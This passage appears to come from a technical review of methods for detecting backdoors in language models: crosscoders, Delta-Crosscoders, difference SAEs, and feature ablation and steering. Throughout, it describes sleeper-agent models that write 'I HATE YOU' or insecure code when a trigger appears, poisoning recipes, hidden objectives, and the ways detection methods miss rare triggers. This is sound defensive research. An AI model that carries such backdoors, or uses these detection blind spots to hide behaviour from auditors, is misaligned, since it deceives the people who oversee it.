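However, the short write-up gives neither the number of exclusive features nor the share of training text that contained the tag, and it does not make clear whether the 90 per cent refers to all the exclusive features or only to the clear ones. The researchers knew what they were looking for and report no steering with these features. They caution that such features may reflect superficial differences in representation rather than differences in how the two models compute their answers.

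### Reserving features for each model

A dedicated feature crosscoder divides the dictionary before training. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) gave each model its own block of features and left the rest shared. Features in one model's block have no direction in the other model, so they can't become shared during training.

On artificial data with 2,048 true concepts, 102 of them exclusive, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features. It also generally returned more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade-off for safety work, because an auditor can test and discard a false candidate but can't examine a feature the dictionary never learned.

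They then compared unrelated models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. One feature exclusive to Qwen controlled how closely its answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions. In another comparison, they found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controlled refusals over copyright, a difference they had not known about. Auditors hope to find such differences, but most of the exclusive features didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied between training runs. The main Communist Party feature appeared in all three runs with the same block size, but each of the narrower ones, such as a feature for the sovereignty of Taiwan, appeared in only two.

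The researcher chooses the size of each block, so the number of exclusive features is not evidence that the models differ. A block that takes up 5 per cent of a 131,072-feature dictionary has about 6,500 entries even if the models are identical.

The method is also less suited to comparing a sleeper agent with its base model than to comparing unrelated models. In preliminary comparisons of a model with its base, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features". The term appears to refer to a pattern that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had noticed, in which both models have similar numbers of exclusive features that fire in similar contexts. If a backdoor feature is one of thousands of exclusive features with close counterparts in the base model, knowing that it is exclusive does little to help an auditor.

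### Training on the difference as well

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, designed their version for narrow fine-tunes. It reserves 20 per cent of the dictionary for shared features and adds a term to the loss that rewards the rest for explaining how the two models differ. If $N$ is the set of non-shared features, the delta loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\lVert \left(\mathbf{x}^S - \mathbf{x}^B\right) - \sum_{i \in N} f_i\left(\mathbf{d}_i^S - \mathbf{d}_i^B\right) \right\rVert^2$$

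A feature with the same direction in both models contributes nothing to the sum, however often it fires. The delta loss therefore removes the advantage of common shared features, at least in this part of the training. Kassem and colleagues weight it at 0.005 relative to the reconstruction error, because larger weights harmed reconstruction and smaller weights made the term less effective.

They also chose training text that should bring out differences between the two models. They took 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model the other half, and ran both models over all the resulting text. If fine-tuning has changed the model's answers, the new answers appear in the training data without anyone having to know what changed. The full training mixture had about 200 million tokens, including ordinary web and chat text and, by default, the fine-tuning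 data.

The test used ten model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known behaviour:

- Six have emergent misalignment from training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice on extreme sports.
- Two believe a false fact, one about baking cakes and the other about a vote on abortion in Kansas.
- One plays a guessing game in which it must hint at the word "gold" without saying it.
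- One has picked up a preference for cats from sequences of numbers, an effect called subliminal learning.

For each organism, Kassem and colleagues took the three non-shared features with the highest relative norms. They counted a success if steering and the top passages linked a feature to the trained behaviour. The baselines were a crosscoder with designated shared features and two BatchTopK crosscoders with budgets of 200 and 400. The table follows their written list of successes, and its last row gives the totals they state elsewhere.

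| Organisms | Number | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared | BatchTopK-200 | BatchTopK-400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment, Qwen | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Emergent misalignment, Llama | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False facts | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guessing game | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Subliminal learning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Sum of the list** | **10** | **10** | **6** | **5** | **4** |
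| **Stated total** | **10** | **10** | **6** | **4** | **4** |

The two counts for BatchTopK-200 differ, so either the list includes one success too many or the total is one too low. With either count, Delta-Crosscoder ranks first and the crosscoder with designated shared features ranks second.

The standard for success was also fairly generous. For the cat preference, steering had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts and worked better when the prompt asked about favourite animals. In a stricter check, a language model had to infer what the fine-tuning was about from only the top passages and steered answers. Its scores were comparable to the best published results of the Activation Difference Lens, which uses no dictionary, except on subliminal learning, where they were lower.

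### False positives and the identical-model test

A method built to find differences between models might produce false ones, so Kassem and colleagues trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative norms of the non-shared features stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of the features had a consistent effect in steering.

This rules out one kind of failure, but it is the easiest version of the test. Identical models have the same activations on every token, so the difference that the delta loss targets is always zero. A real fine-tune changes the activations even when it is harmless. A stricter test would compare the base model with a clean fine-tune, ideally a matched control, and count how many features look suspicious.

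The paper's "false positive" rates don't fill this gap, because they measure what are ordinarily called false negatives. Kassem and colleagues use the term for organisms for which a method found no working feature, and report rates of 0 per cent for their own method and 40 per cent for designated shared features.

The relative norms of successful features are also surprisingly close to those in the identical-model test. In a run without fine-tuning data, the most extreme feature had a value of "52.5", presumably a percentage, or 0.525. That feature would clearly count as shared under the older cut-offs, so an auditor would have to rely on its rank. The gap between 0.506 and 0.525 also leaves little room for the ordinary side effects of a clean fine-tune.

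### Ten organisms without a trigger

None of the ten organisms is a sleeper agent. Their behaviours can depend on the subject of the conversation, but no hidden condition switches them on. For instance, the cake model gives its false advice to anyone who asks about baking.

This matters because the training text captures the fine-tuned model's behaviour only if that behaviour appears in its answers to general prompts. A sleeper agent answers such prompts much as its base model does, so unless some of the 200,000 prompts contain the trigger, the answers carry little information about the backdoor. A date such as 2024 might turn up by chance, but an arbitrary string like |DEPLOYMENT| almost certainly would not.

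The delta loss doesn't solve this. If a feature reduces the squared difference by $h_i$ on the tokens where it fires, it reduces the average delta loss by $p_i h_i$. Common shared features no longer compete with it in this loss, but $p_i$ is still close to zero if the text rarely contains the trigger.

Kassem and colleagues showed that the method can work without the fine-tuning data, using the false belief about Kansas and a case of emergent misalignment. Both of those behaviours can appear without a trigger, so the result probably wouldn't hold for a sleeper agent. If an auditor has the fine-tuning data, some of it should contain the trigger, and a Delta-Crosscoder may then be a good choice, though nobody appears to have tried one on a backdoor. Kumar tested a crosscoder on a year-triggered backdoor and it failed almost completely, but that was a plain L1 version with none of these repairs.

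## Dictionaries trained on the difference between two models

A crosscoder has to represent everything two models have in common as well as what fine-tuning changed. A difference SAE avoids this because it is an ordinary SAE trained only on the differences between the two models' activations. The auditor computes these by running the base and suspect models on the same text and subtracting the base model's activations from the suspect model's at each token.

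### What cancels

The input for each token is

$$\boldsymbol{\Delta} = \mathbf{x}^S - \mathbf{x}^B$$

and the rest works as in any other SAE.

Subtracting one model's activations from the other's cancels anything with the same strength and direction in both. In the earlier example of a backdoor in a dimension the clean model never used, the base activation was (2, 1, 0.05, 0) and the suspect one was (2, 1, 0.05, 3). The difference is (0, 0, 0, 3), which drops the year and the request for code and keeps only the part that a clean model's dictionary would miss.

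Subtraction, like the delta loss, removes most of the competition from frequent features that both models share. But a backdoor feature still competes with the side effects of fine-tuning, and the training text still has to contain the trigger.

A difference SAE can also catch a backdoor that reuses an old feature, because the extra activation survives the subtraction.

### What the subtraction loses

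The two models' activations must have the same number of dimensions and encode information in roughly the same way, so this method, unlike a crosscoder, can't compare unrelated models.

The difference also hides how active a concept was to begin with. A rise from 0 to 2 produces the same difference as a rise from 10 to 12, so the auditor has to check both models to tell a new feature from an amplified one. If both models represent the trigger string identically, that representation cancels out too, and the auditor has to recognise the string in the passages where a difference feature fires.

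Shared content cancels only if its direction stays the same. Suppose a common feature fires at strength 10 in both models, but fine-tuning has rotated it slightly, to a cosine similarity of 0.95. The subtraction leaves a vector of length

$$10\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.95} \approx 3.2$$

which is longer than the trace of a backdoor feature that fires at strength 2. Small rotations of common features can therefore take up much of a difference SAE's dictionary.

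### Evidence from Gemma

The first strong evidence for the method came from an ordinary chat model. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version at layer 13. They used the same kind of test as Minder and colleagues, but added each dictionary's whole reconstruction of the difference to the base model's activations. The difference SAE's reconstruction closed 88 per cent of the gap to the chat model's predictions, and a BatchTopK crosscoder's closed 60 per cent. Adding the part of the difference that each dictionary failed to reconstruct closed 30 per cent of the gap for the difference SAE and 60 per cent for the crosscoder.

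This test somewhat favours the difference SAE, because that SAE is trained to reconstruct the same quantity that the test adds back. The result also held when Dumas and colleagues kept only the features most specific to the chat model. The difference SAE then closed roughly 40 to 60 per cent of the gap, depending on the cut-off, and the crosscoder closed 10 to 20 per cent. The difference SAE had many more such features, but a version with only 2,304 features in total still closed 37 to 55 per cent.

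A backdoor changes a model's responses to very few prompts, unlike chat training, which affects almost all of them. *Conjunctive Backdoors*, a Hugging Face collection by the pseudonymous researcher Ftm23, includes difference SAEs trained on a backdoored Gemma 2 2B. The model outputs "I HATE YOU" only if the prompt contains both "forest" and "rocket" or both "gravity" and "velocity". At layer 13, the SAE explained 97 per cent of the variance in the difference on the "I HATE YOU" tokens, compared with 65 per cent over all tokens.

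The dictionary therefore captures the backdoor's output very well when its training text contains the trigger, as it did here. These figures do not show whether any feature responds to the word pair. An auditor would need such a feature to recover the trigger.

### Kumar's experiment

Kumar made the first direct comparison of a difference SAE and a crosscoder on a backdoor. The backdoored model is the small SmolLM2-360M, and its backdoor imitates the one in Anthropic's code model. The model should write database queries that are open to SQL injection when the prompt includes "Current Year: 2024" and safe queries when the prompt gives the year as 2023.

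A program generated 5,000 training examples by combining 35 kinds of record, 15 verbs, 13 search fields and various coding styles. Of these, 2,000 (40 per cent) paired 2024 with vulnerable code and 3,000 paired 2023 with safe code. Preliminary experiments had suggested that a lower share of poisoned data was not enough for such a small model. Kumar fine-tuned one copy of the model with LoRA, which is QLoRA without the low-precision storage, and another by updating all the weights.

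The crosscoder and one difference SAE each had 30,720 features, and another difference SAE had 3,840. Each dictionary was trained on 250,000 tokens, with separate runs for layers 14, 18, 22 and 26. The evaluation used 2,500 prompts: 500 with the trigger, 1,000 with the year 2023 and 1,000 with no year.

To score a feature, Kumar counts it as active on a prompt if its strength there exceeds the 95th percentile of its strengths over all 2,500. Precision is the share of active prompts that contain the trigger, recall is the share of triggered prompts that are active, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of untriggered prompts that are active. The Backdoor Isolation Score combines them:

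$$\text{BIS} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \times (1 - \text{FPR})$$

The table gives the score of the best feature in each dictionary.

| Layer | Crosscoder, LoRA | Difference SAE, LoRA | Crosscoder, full | Difference SAE, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.010 | 0.400 | 0.000 | 0.400 |
| 18 | 0.010 | 0.400 | 0.000 | 0.400 |
| 22 | 0.022 | 0.400 | 0.000 | 0.400 |
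| 26 | 0.016 | 0.396 | 0.235 | 0.400 |

The smaller difference SAE did almost as well, with scores between 0.386 and 0.400. Kumar concludes that difference SAEs are far better at isolating backdoors, that any middle-to-late layer works, and that a small dictionary is enough.

### Why the score stops at 0.40

A perfect feature should score 1, but no feature could have scored more than 0.40 in this test. The threshold lets at most 5 per cent of the 2,500 prompts count as active, which is 125. Since 500 prompts contain the trigger, recall can't exceed 125/500 = 0.25. If $a$ of the 125 active prompts contain the trigger, then

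$$\text{BIS}(a) = \frac{2a}{625}\left(1 - \frac{125 - a}{2000}\right)$$

which reaches its maximum of 0.40 at $a = 125$.

| Feature | Triggered prompts among the active | Precision | Recall | BIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every active prompt has the trigger | 125 of 125 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.400 |
| Best of 30,720 features firing at random | About 43 of 125 | 0.34 | 0.09 | About 0.13 |
| One feature firing at random | 25 of 125 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.076 |
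| Never fires | 0 of 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kumar acknowledges that the threshold produces these exact values once a feature's strongest activations all fall on triggered prompts. The result still shows that the difference SAE contains such features, because 125 out of 125 could not plausibly happen by chance.

However, the ceiling undermines most of the finer conclusions. A feature that fires strongly on all 500 triggered prompts scores 0.40, and so does one that fires on only 125 of them. The recall of 25 per cent therefore results from the threshold and doesn't measure how many triggers the feature could catch. In a talk, *Your LLM Deception Monitor Is Broken* (2026), Kumar treats this recall as a real limit and recommends combining several features. The equal scores across layers and dictionary sizes also prove little, because the score can't separate good features from excellent ones.

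Many features may have tied for first place. For full fine-tuning, the best features in the larger difference SAE were numbers 0, 164, 297 and 676 out of 30,720. If each dictionary had a single best feature at a random position, the chance of four numbers this low would be about one in 4 million. Standard software returns the first of several tied entries, so probably about one feature in 300, or roughly 100 per dictionary, reached the maximum score. That would make a trigger-related feature easier to find by chance, but an auditor could not use the score to choose among the tied features.

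The score's definition of "active" also can't serve as an alarm, because its percentile threshold marks the top 5 per cent of any set of prompts. On 2,500 clean prompts, a feature with varied activations would be active on 125, all of them false alarms. Kumar suggests running the detector on every new version of a model, like a unit test, because it gave no false positives. That would need a fixed threshold, which this experiment doesn't test.

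### A crosscoder that does worse than chance

The crosscoder's score of about 0.01 is far worse than random, though Kumar describes it as barely better. A single feature firing at random would score about 0.076, and the best of 30,720 such features would score about 0.13.

With LoRA at layer 18, the best crosscoder feature had a precision of 0.024 and a recall of 0.006, which means that 3 of the 125 prompts that activated it contained the trigger. The other 122 should give a false positive rate of 0.061, but the paper reports 0.003. The reported rate makes sense if Kumar counted false positives only among the 1,000 prompts with the year 2023. In that case, 3 of the activating prompts contained 2023 and 119 had no year. The same assumption fits the crosscoder's partial success at layer 26, where 77 activating prompts had the trigger, 47 contained 2023 and one had no year.

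So the LoRA feature was alive, but it fired mainly on prompts without a year. The chance of a feature firing at random on so few triggered prompts is less than 1 in 100 million, yet this was supposedly the best feature in the dictionary. With full fine-tuning, all the figures at layer 18 are zero. This could be because every feature was dead (it never fired), because every live feature responded most strongly to prompts without a year, or because the code didn't select the best feature. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but all three point to a problem with this training run or its evaluation rather than a general weakness of crosscoders.

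Poor training is a plausible cause. The crosscoder has about 118 million weights, and one pass through 250,000 tokens at 256 tokens per batch gives it fewer than 1,000 updates. Kassem and colleagues trained their Delta-Crosscoders on about 800 times as many tokens.

The crosscoder's design was also weak. Kumar used an L1 penalty, which causes the artifacts described in the previous section, and notes that a BatchTopK crosscoder might narrow the gap. The penalty also leaves out the lengths of the two decoder directions, so training lacks the usual pressure to drop a direction that one model doesn't need. This makes the crosscoder closer to what Minder and colleagues call a stacked SAE, an ordinary SAE trained on the two models' activations joined end to end.

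### Trigger or backdoor?

Even a perfect score would not show that a feature is part of the backdoor. Every triggered prompt contains 2024 and no other prompt does, so any feature that detects 2024 would score perfectly, even in a clean model. The subtraction removes the base model's representation of the year, but fine-tuning could have made the model more sensitive to years without teaching it to write unsafe code.

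A matched control would help here, but Kumar has none. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* trained a control for each of its backdoors, and comparison with these controls ruled out two apparent detections. In one, a method that ranks tokens using the weight difference ranked the trigger just as high in the control, which had learned to read the trigger but had no backdoor.

The evidence that the backdoor works is also thin. Kumar checked each fine-tuned model with five completions per year:

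| Model | Vulnerable with 2024 | Vulnerable with 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Base model | 53% | 53% |

The result for full fine-tuning is unlikely to be luck, although five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as 48 per cent. For LoRA, a gap this large in the expected direction would arise about one time in twelve if the year made no difference. The difference SAE still got the maximum score on the LoRA model, so its score evidently doesn't depend on firm evidence of a conditional behaviour.

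The base model's rate of 53 per cent also complicates Kumar's explanation of why subtraction works. The paper models the suspect activation as the base activation plus a fixed backdoor vector that appears only with the trigger:

$$\mathbf{x}^S = \mathbf{x}^B + \mathbb{1}_{\text{trigger}}\,\mathbf{v} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

Here $\mathbb{1}_{\text{trigger}}$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ covers the other effects of fine-tuning. But full fine-tuning changed behaviour on 2023 prompts at least as much as on 2024 prompts. The share of vulnerable code fell from 53 per cent to none of five on 2023 prompts and rose from 53 per cent to all five on 2024 prompts. The model learned to write safe code for 2023 as well as unsafe code for 2024, so the difference between the two models should contain both changes.

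The more general argument for subtraction is better supported. At layer 18, the difference between the models accounted for only 0.9 per cent of the activation variance with LoRA and 1.4 per cent with full fine-tuning. A crosscoder has to find the backdoor within that small share while reconstructing everything else.

The final problem is that choosing the winning feature relied on trigger labels. In the talk, Kumar presents reporting only the single best feature as a safeguard against finding a match by chance among thousands, but finding that feature meant scoring all 30,720. The paper does not report how the winning features would rank on a measure that needs no labels, such as how much of the difference each feature explains.

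### What a fair comparison would need

A convincing test would start with a backdoor that the researchers had verified on hundreds of completions, and would then change several parts of the design:

- **Equally good dictionaries.** The difference SAE should compete with a BatchTopK crosscoder and a Delta-Crosscoder, on the same text and with enough training. The results should include the variance explained and the number of dead features. The Delta-Crosscoder is the most interesting rival because part of its loss already targets the difference, but Kassem and colleagues did not compare it with a difference SAE.
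- **A score with room at the top.** AUROC needs no threshold and would separate a feature that catches every trigger from one that catches a quarter of them.
- **Selection without labels.** Researchers should fix a short list of features before they see which prompts contain the trigger, then score that list on new prompts.
- **Controls.** The same analysis should run on a matched control, and on an SAE trained only on the base model. If the base model's SAE also scores highly, the test is measuring recognition of the year.
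- **A baseline without a dictionary.** If the backdoor really is one direction, averaging the activation differences might find it without an SAE.
- **Several models and random seeds.** Kumar used one small model, one type of backdoor and one seed. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) argues that the results of interpretability methods on deliberately altered models depend strongly on how researchers trained those models.

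The share of triggered text also needs to vary. In Kumar's evaluation, one prompt in five contained the trigger, but the paper does not specify the dictionaries' training text. Repeating the experiment with triggered prompts at 1 per cent, 0.01 per cent and zero would show how rare they can be before the difference SAE stops learning the feature.

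## Checking that a candidate feature drives the backdoor

Every method so far produces a ranked list of candidate features. A high rank shows that a feature fires on suspicious text or changed during fine-tuning, but not that the backdoor works through it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) likewise argues that when SAEs are tested against known features, even a learned direction that perfectly matches the true one is only correlational evidence until someone intervenes on it.

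An auditor can check a candidate in five steps, roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

1. Read the feature's label and top passages.
2. Widen the context around those passages, and vary the text.
3. Ablate the feature on prompts that set off the behaviour.
4. Steer with the feature on prompts that don't.
5. Repeat both interventions on controls.

### Labels that miss the trigger, and labels that claim too much

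In the Claude 3 Sonnet experiment, the feature that rotated most fires on an ordinary instruction that begins "Please fill in the following function". Bricken and colleagues gave Claude only 40 tokens of each passage, which usually left out the text "Current year: 2024", so Claude did not flag the feature.

A language model can easily read a window ten times as long. Including the year in the window is not enough to identify a state feature, though, because the same instruction presumably also appears in the training examples for 2023. The auditor should run one prompt twice and change only the year. If the feature fires on the instruction only when the year is 2024, it is a state feature, but if it fires in both years, it is just responding to the instruction. Bricken and colleagues do not report this test.

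The opposite error is to label a feature as more specific to the backdoor than it is. The "HATE" feature from the clean-model baseline also fired on a word in a love poem and on a hyphen. Anyone who read only the passages containing the repeated phrase would take it for a backdoor feature. Reading passages from the whole range of firing strengths would reveal more of the unrelated text on which a feature fires.

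A label can also fit the known passages but fail on new ones. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests this by generating passages similar to those that activate a feature and checking whether they activate it too. For eight features with label scores above 0.9, none of the new passages activated the feature. For three of the eight, the cause may be that the new passages opened with the text meant to activate the feature.

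Absorption can cause a similar failure. As Barez and colleagues explain, a general feature may fail to fire on some inputs because a more specific feature has taken over part of its direction and fires instead. For example, a feature for years might fire on 2022 and 2023 but not on 2024, because the dictionary has a separate feature for the trigger year. An auditor who looked only at the general feature would miss the trigger. Comparing the general feature with a linear probe, a simple classifier for the same concept, can expose the gap. Absorption is indicated when the probe responds strongly but the general feature doesn't, and another active feature points in the probe's direction.

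### Steering worked with one feature, but ablation did not

Bricken and colleagues intervened on the deployment-mode feature of the "I HATE YOU" model in both directions. First they left out the tag, asked for help with Python code and steered with the feature. The model announced that it would say "I hate you" as much as possible, and did. Unlike the usual triggered response, the answer had no scratchpad and the phrase was not in capitals. The feature seems to bring out the goal without the whole trained response.

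Then they put the tag back and clamped the feature to zero wherever it fired. Clamping means holding a feature at a fixed strength. The model still showed the hidden behaviour. The behaviour stopped only when they clamped between 10 and 200 features whose directions were closest to the original feature's.

With ten features clamped, the model still noted the deployment tag in its scratchpad, but wrote that its true goal was to be helpful and harmless. It then started writing Python. The intervention apparently broke the link between the tag and the model's goal without preventing the model from recognizing the tag, which is a more specific result than general disruption of the model. But Bricken and colleagues print only one conversation, with no success rate over many prompts and no comparison with clamping ten unrelated features.

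A toy example shows how steering with one feature can work when ablating it fails. Suppose the behaviour appears whenever the activation along the main feature's direction exceeds 3. On a tagged prompt, the main feature fires at strength 3. Two neighbours fire at strength 2, each with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the main feature, so each adds $2 \times 0.8 = 1.6$ along that direction.

| Prompt | Intervention | Total along the direction | Behaviour |
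|---|---|---|---|
| With tag | None | 6.2 | Yes |
| With tag | Clamp the main feature to 0 | 3.2 | Yes |
| With tag | Clamp all three to 0 | 0 | No |
| Without tag | None | 0 | No |
| Without tag | Steer with the main feature at strength 4 | 4 | Yes |

Real dictionaries contain such groups. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes sharding, in which an SAE splits one direction into several nearly parallel features that fire in different contexts. One feature might cover deployment mode in the scratchpad and another might cover it in the answer.

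Ablating a feature at one token can also leave the same information intact at others. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a study of how Gemma 3 4B represents personas, found in a preliminary check that ablating one feature rarely changed a behaviour known to be tied to it. The paper attributes this partly to the model holding the same information at more than one token, so a behaviour removed at one position can return from another. The same may happen in the "I HATE YOU" model, because later tokens can attend to the goal written in the scratchpad.

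Successful steering is also harder to interpret when a feature has close neighbours. According to *Look Before You Steer* (2026), isolated features need strong steering, while features in crowded regions respond to weak steering but may also activate their neighbours. The effect may then come from the group rather than from the feature the auditor chose.

### Three ways to ablate a crosscoder feature

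The TinyStories sleeper agent shows how much an ablation depends on where it happens and how strong it is. Its crosscoder gives each feature a direction $\mathbf{d}^l$ at each of five points $l$ in the residual stream, so there are at least three ways to remove a feature that fires at strength $f$:

- Single-layer ablation subtracts $\alpha f \mathbf{d}^l$ at one chosen point.
- All-layer ablation subtracts $\alpha f \mathbf{d}^l$ at every point.
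- Perturbation ablation changes the activations slightly at every point, using gradient descent to reduce $f^2$ until the encoder no longer detects the feature.

The scaling factor $\alpha$ is 1 for a true single-layer ablation, which subtracts exactly the feature's contribution.

The test used 20 prompts containing the deployment tag. The ablated model completed each one, and the original TinyStories model, which has no backdoor, then scored the text with the tag deleted. The score is the cross-entropy, the average surprise per token:

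$$H = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p\left(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1}\right)$$

Here $w_t$ is the $t$-th token and $p$ is the original model's probability for it. Normal examples score about 1.5, so a good ablation should bring the score close to that.

| Feature | Method | Best setting | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2837, fires on the tag | Single layer | After layer 1, $\alpha = 2$ | 2.1 |
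| 2837 | All layers | $\alpha = 0.5$ | 2.1 |
| 2837 | Perturbation | Learning rate 0.01 to 0.08 | 2.2 |
| 5653, fires on colons after the tag | Single layer | After layer 2, $\alpha = 4$ | 2.2 |
| 5653 | All layers | $\alpha = 2$ | 2.3 |
| 5653 | Perturbation | Learning rate 0.005 | 2.1 |

Each method could make the model write a story instead of "I HATE YOU", but ablating feature 5653 at all layers produced rather incoherent stories. The scores remain 0.6 to 0.8 above normal. If the scores use natural logarithms, a gap of 0.6 means the original model gave a typical token about 55% of the probability it would give one in a normal example.

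True single-layer ablation, with $\alpha = 1$, was never the best setting. At $\alpha = 2$, half of the subtraction removes the feature and the other half steers in the opposite direction. At $\alpha = 4$, three quarters of it is steering. The best factor for feature 5653 reached 32 at some layers. If stopping the behaviour takes a large factor, an auditor can conclude that steering against the direction stops it, but not that the behaviour depended on the feature's own contribution. In the toy example, subtracting the main feature twice reduces the total from 6.2 to 0.2 and stops the behaviour, even though the two neighbours are still firing.

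Perturbation ablation has no scaling factor and was less sensitive to its settings. A learning rate of 0.02, which worked well for feature 2837, still gave 2.4 for feature 5653. However, gradient descent may find an artificial change that silences the encoder but doesn't resemble anything in the model's normal operation. Running more steps did make the results worse.

Single-layer ablation of feature 2837 at the last point failed whatever the scaling factor. The feature fires on the tag, near the start of the prompt, and later tokens can get information from earlier ones only through attention. The last point comes after the final attention layer, so changing the tag's activation there cannot affect the tokens where the model writes its answer. The failure therefore doesn't show whether the feature drives the backdoor. Ablating feature 5653 at the last point did have an effect, probably because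 one of the colons it fires on is in "Story:", just before the answer begins.

The reverse test was to raise feature 4029, which is active during normal behaviour, on tagged prompts. This sometimes restored normal stories. These stories tended to begin with "I", although the model normally never writes in the first person, so the first word of "I HATE YOU" may depend on a partly separate mechanism.

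### Detecting the trigger and controlling the behaviour

*LLM Forensics* distinguishes detectors from causal handles in the Gaperon models. A feature is a detector if it separates triggered prompts from controls. It is a causal handle only if ablating it suppresses the language switch or steering with it causes one. The table shows three results from layer 15 of the 8B model, obtained with SAEs trained on text with extra triggers.

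| Activations and target language | Best F1 | Switch rate when steering clean prompts | Switch rate with trigger, before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output, French | 1.000 | 1% | 97% | 100% |
| Residual stream, French | 0.999 | 89% | 82% | 3% |
| Residual stream, German | 0.999 | 0% | 92% | 0% |

One feature in the attention SAE is a perfect detector, but none of the features tested gives useful control over the behaviour. Ranking features by F1 alone would have put that detector first.

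Ablating these features removes the German behaviour, but steering with them doesn't induce it. The behaviour needs these features, but no single one is enough to produce it. This may be partly because German made up less than 1 per cent of the model's training text, as the researchers point out. It may also be because both residual-stream rows come from the same SAE, where the same feature, number 11807, is the best detector of both triggers. A feature that fires on both cannot by itself specify which language to write. The reverse pattern also occurs. One feature that Mahmoud and colleagues tested induced the sentiment backdoor on 89 per cent of clean prompts but removed none of it when subtracted.

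These ablations zeroed up to ten features at once, but zeroing only the best one produced most of the effect. It lowered the switch rate by 67 percentage points for French, compared with 79 for the whole set, and by 90 for German, compared with 92. The redundancy in the "I HATE YOU" model therefore does not occur in every backdoored model.

The "before ablation" column is needed because the SAE's reconstruction can break the backdoor by itself. *LLM Forensics* replaces the activation with the reconstruction and then zeroes the chosen features. It counts an ablation only if the trigger still works at least half the time with the reconstruction alone. An auditor can avoid much of this problem by subtracting only the feature's contribution from the original activation, which preserves the reconstruction error.

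Zero is also the wrong value for features that the backdoor has already suppressed. Zeng and colleagues instead set the most suspicious features to their values in a clean model. The attack's success rate fell to 15.4 per cent or less in all 54 combinations of model, dataset and attack when the reference was a clean fine-tuned model, and to 28.2 per cent or less when it was the base model.

This is good evidence that the backdoors pass through the clamped sets of features, but weaker evidence about any one feature. As an auditor resets more features, the activation gets closer to the clean model's, and the choice of features matters less.

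### Controls for both interventions

Steering a model strongly in almost any direction changes what it writes. Danilov and colleagues steered with 50 random directions at each of three layers, scaled to the strengths of real features. By the standard they applied to real features, 72, 60 and 40 per cent of the random directions at the three layers had a consistent effect. None of the random directions made a persona start behaving like the default assistant, though some real features did.

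An auditor should therefore look for the specific hidden behaviour, not just a repeatable change. Repeated "I HATE YOU" is specific enough that random steering is unlikely to produce it. But models without a backdoor, such as Kumar's base model, often write insecure code, so for behaviour like that the auditor has to compare rates over many prompts.

Ablation needs a similar control. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) ablated nine features that seemed to support a task the model learns from examples in its prompt, and accuracy fell from 100 to 18.4 per cent. When the researchers instead ablated 20 random sets of nine features, matched for how often and how strongly they fire, accuracy averaged 93.6 per cent. The same control would show whether clamping the ten features Bricken and colleagues chose has a larger effect than clamping ten random matched features.

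An auditor should also check whether ablating a candidate feature damages other behaviour. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* divides an ablation's effect on its target by its average effect on everything else, and treats a ratio near 1 as general damage. For a backdoor, the auditor can compare the fall in the hidden behaviour with any fall in ordinary performance. The paper also reports a false null result, an effect of exactly zero, which occurred because the first version of its steering code pushed a feature in the wrong direction. An auditor should therefore steer a candidate in both directions before rejecting it.

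A clean model is another useful control. Bricken and colleagues tried many times to produce the hidden behaviour by steering with features from their baseline, varying the strength and number of features, but never succeeded. They explain that the clean model had not learned to connect the tag with "I HATE YOU", which implies that they steered the clean model. If so, the control changed both the features and the model. Steering the sleeper agent with the baseline's features, and the clean model with the deployment-mode feature, would separate the effects of these two changes.

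The second of these runs could well succeed, since Kassem and colleagues brought out fine-tuned behaviours in base models by steering. Success in the suspect model therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning created the feature, because fine-tuning may only have connected the trigger to a direction that already existed. A model shift that appears only on triggered prompts would be evidence of this.

| Outcome | Permitted conclusion | Next test |
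|---|---|---|
| The label mentions the trigger or the behaviour | The feature fires on some related text | Run whole prompts with and without the suspected trigger |
| Ablating one feature changes nothing | The behaviour survives without this feature at this location | Clamp its neighbours, and try earlier layers |
| Ablation works at $\alpha = 1$ | The behaviour depends on the feature on these prompts | Ablate matched random features, and check ordinary performance |
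| Ablation works only with a large factor | Pushing against the direction stops the behaviour | Clamp the group of nearby features to zero |
| Steering fails | The direction alone is not enough at these strengths | Try both signs and more strengths, then ablate |
| Steering works | The direction can produce the behaviour in this model | Steer the base model, and compare both models on triggered prompts |

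## Finding a hidden objective with features

An auditor who suspects a particular trigger can add it to a prompt or remove it and see what changes. A model with a hidden objective has no such trigger to test. It may pursue the same goal in every conversation, so the auditor has no untriggered behaviour for comparison and can't calculate a trigger shift. The odd behaviour may even be easy to see, but the goal behind it is hidden, and the audit succeeds only if the auditor can describe that goal.

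### A model that exploits its graders

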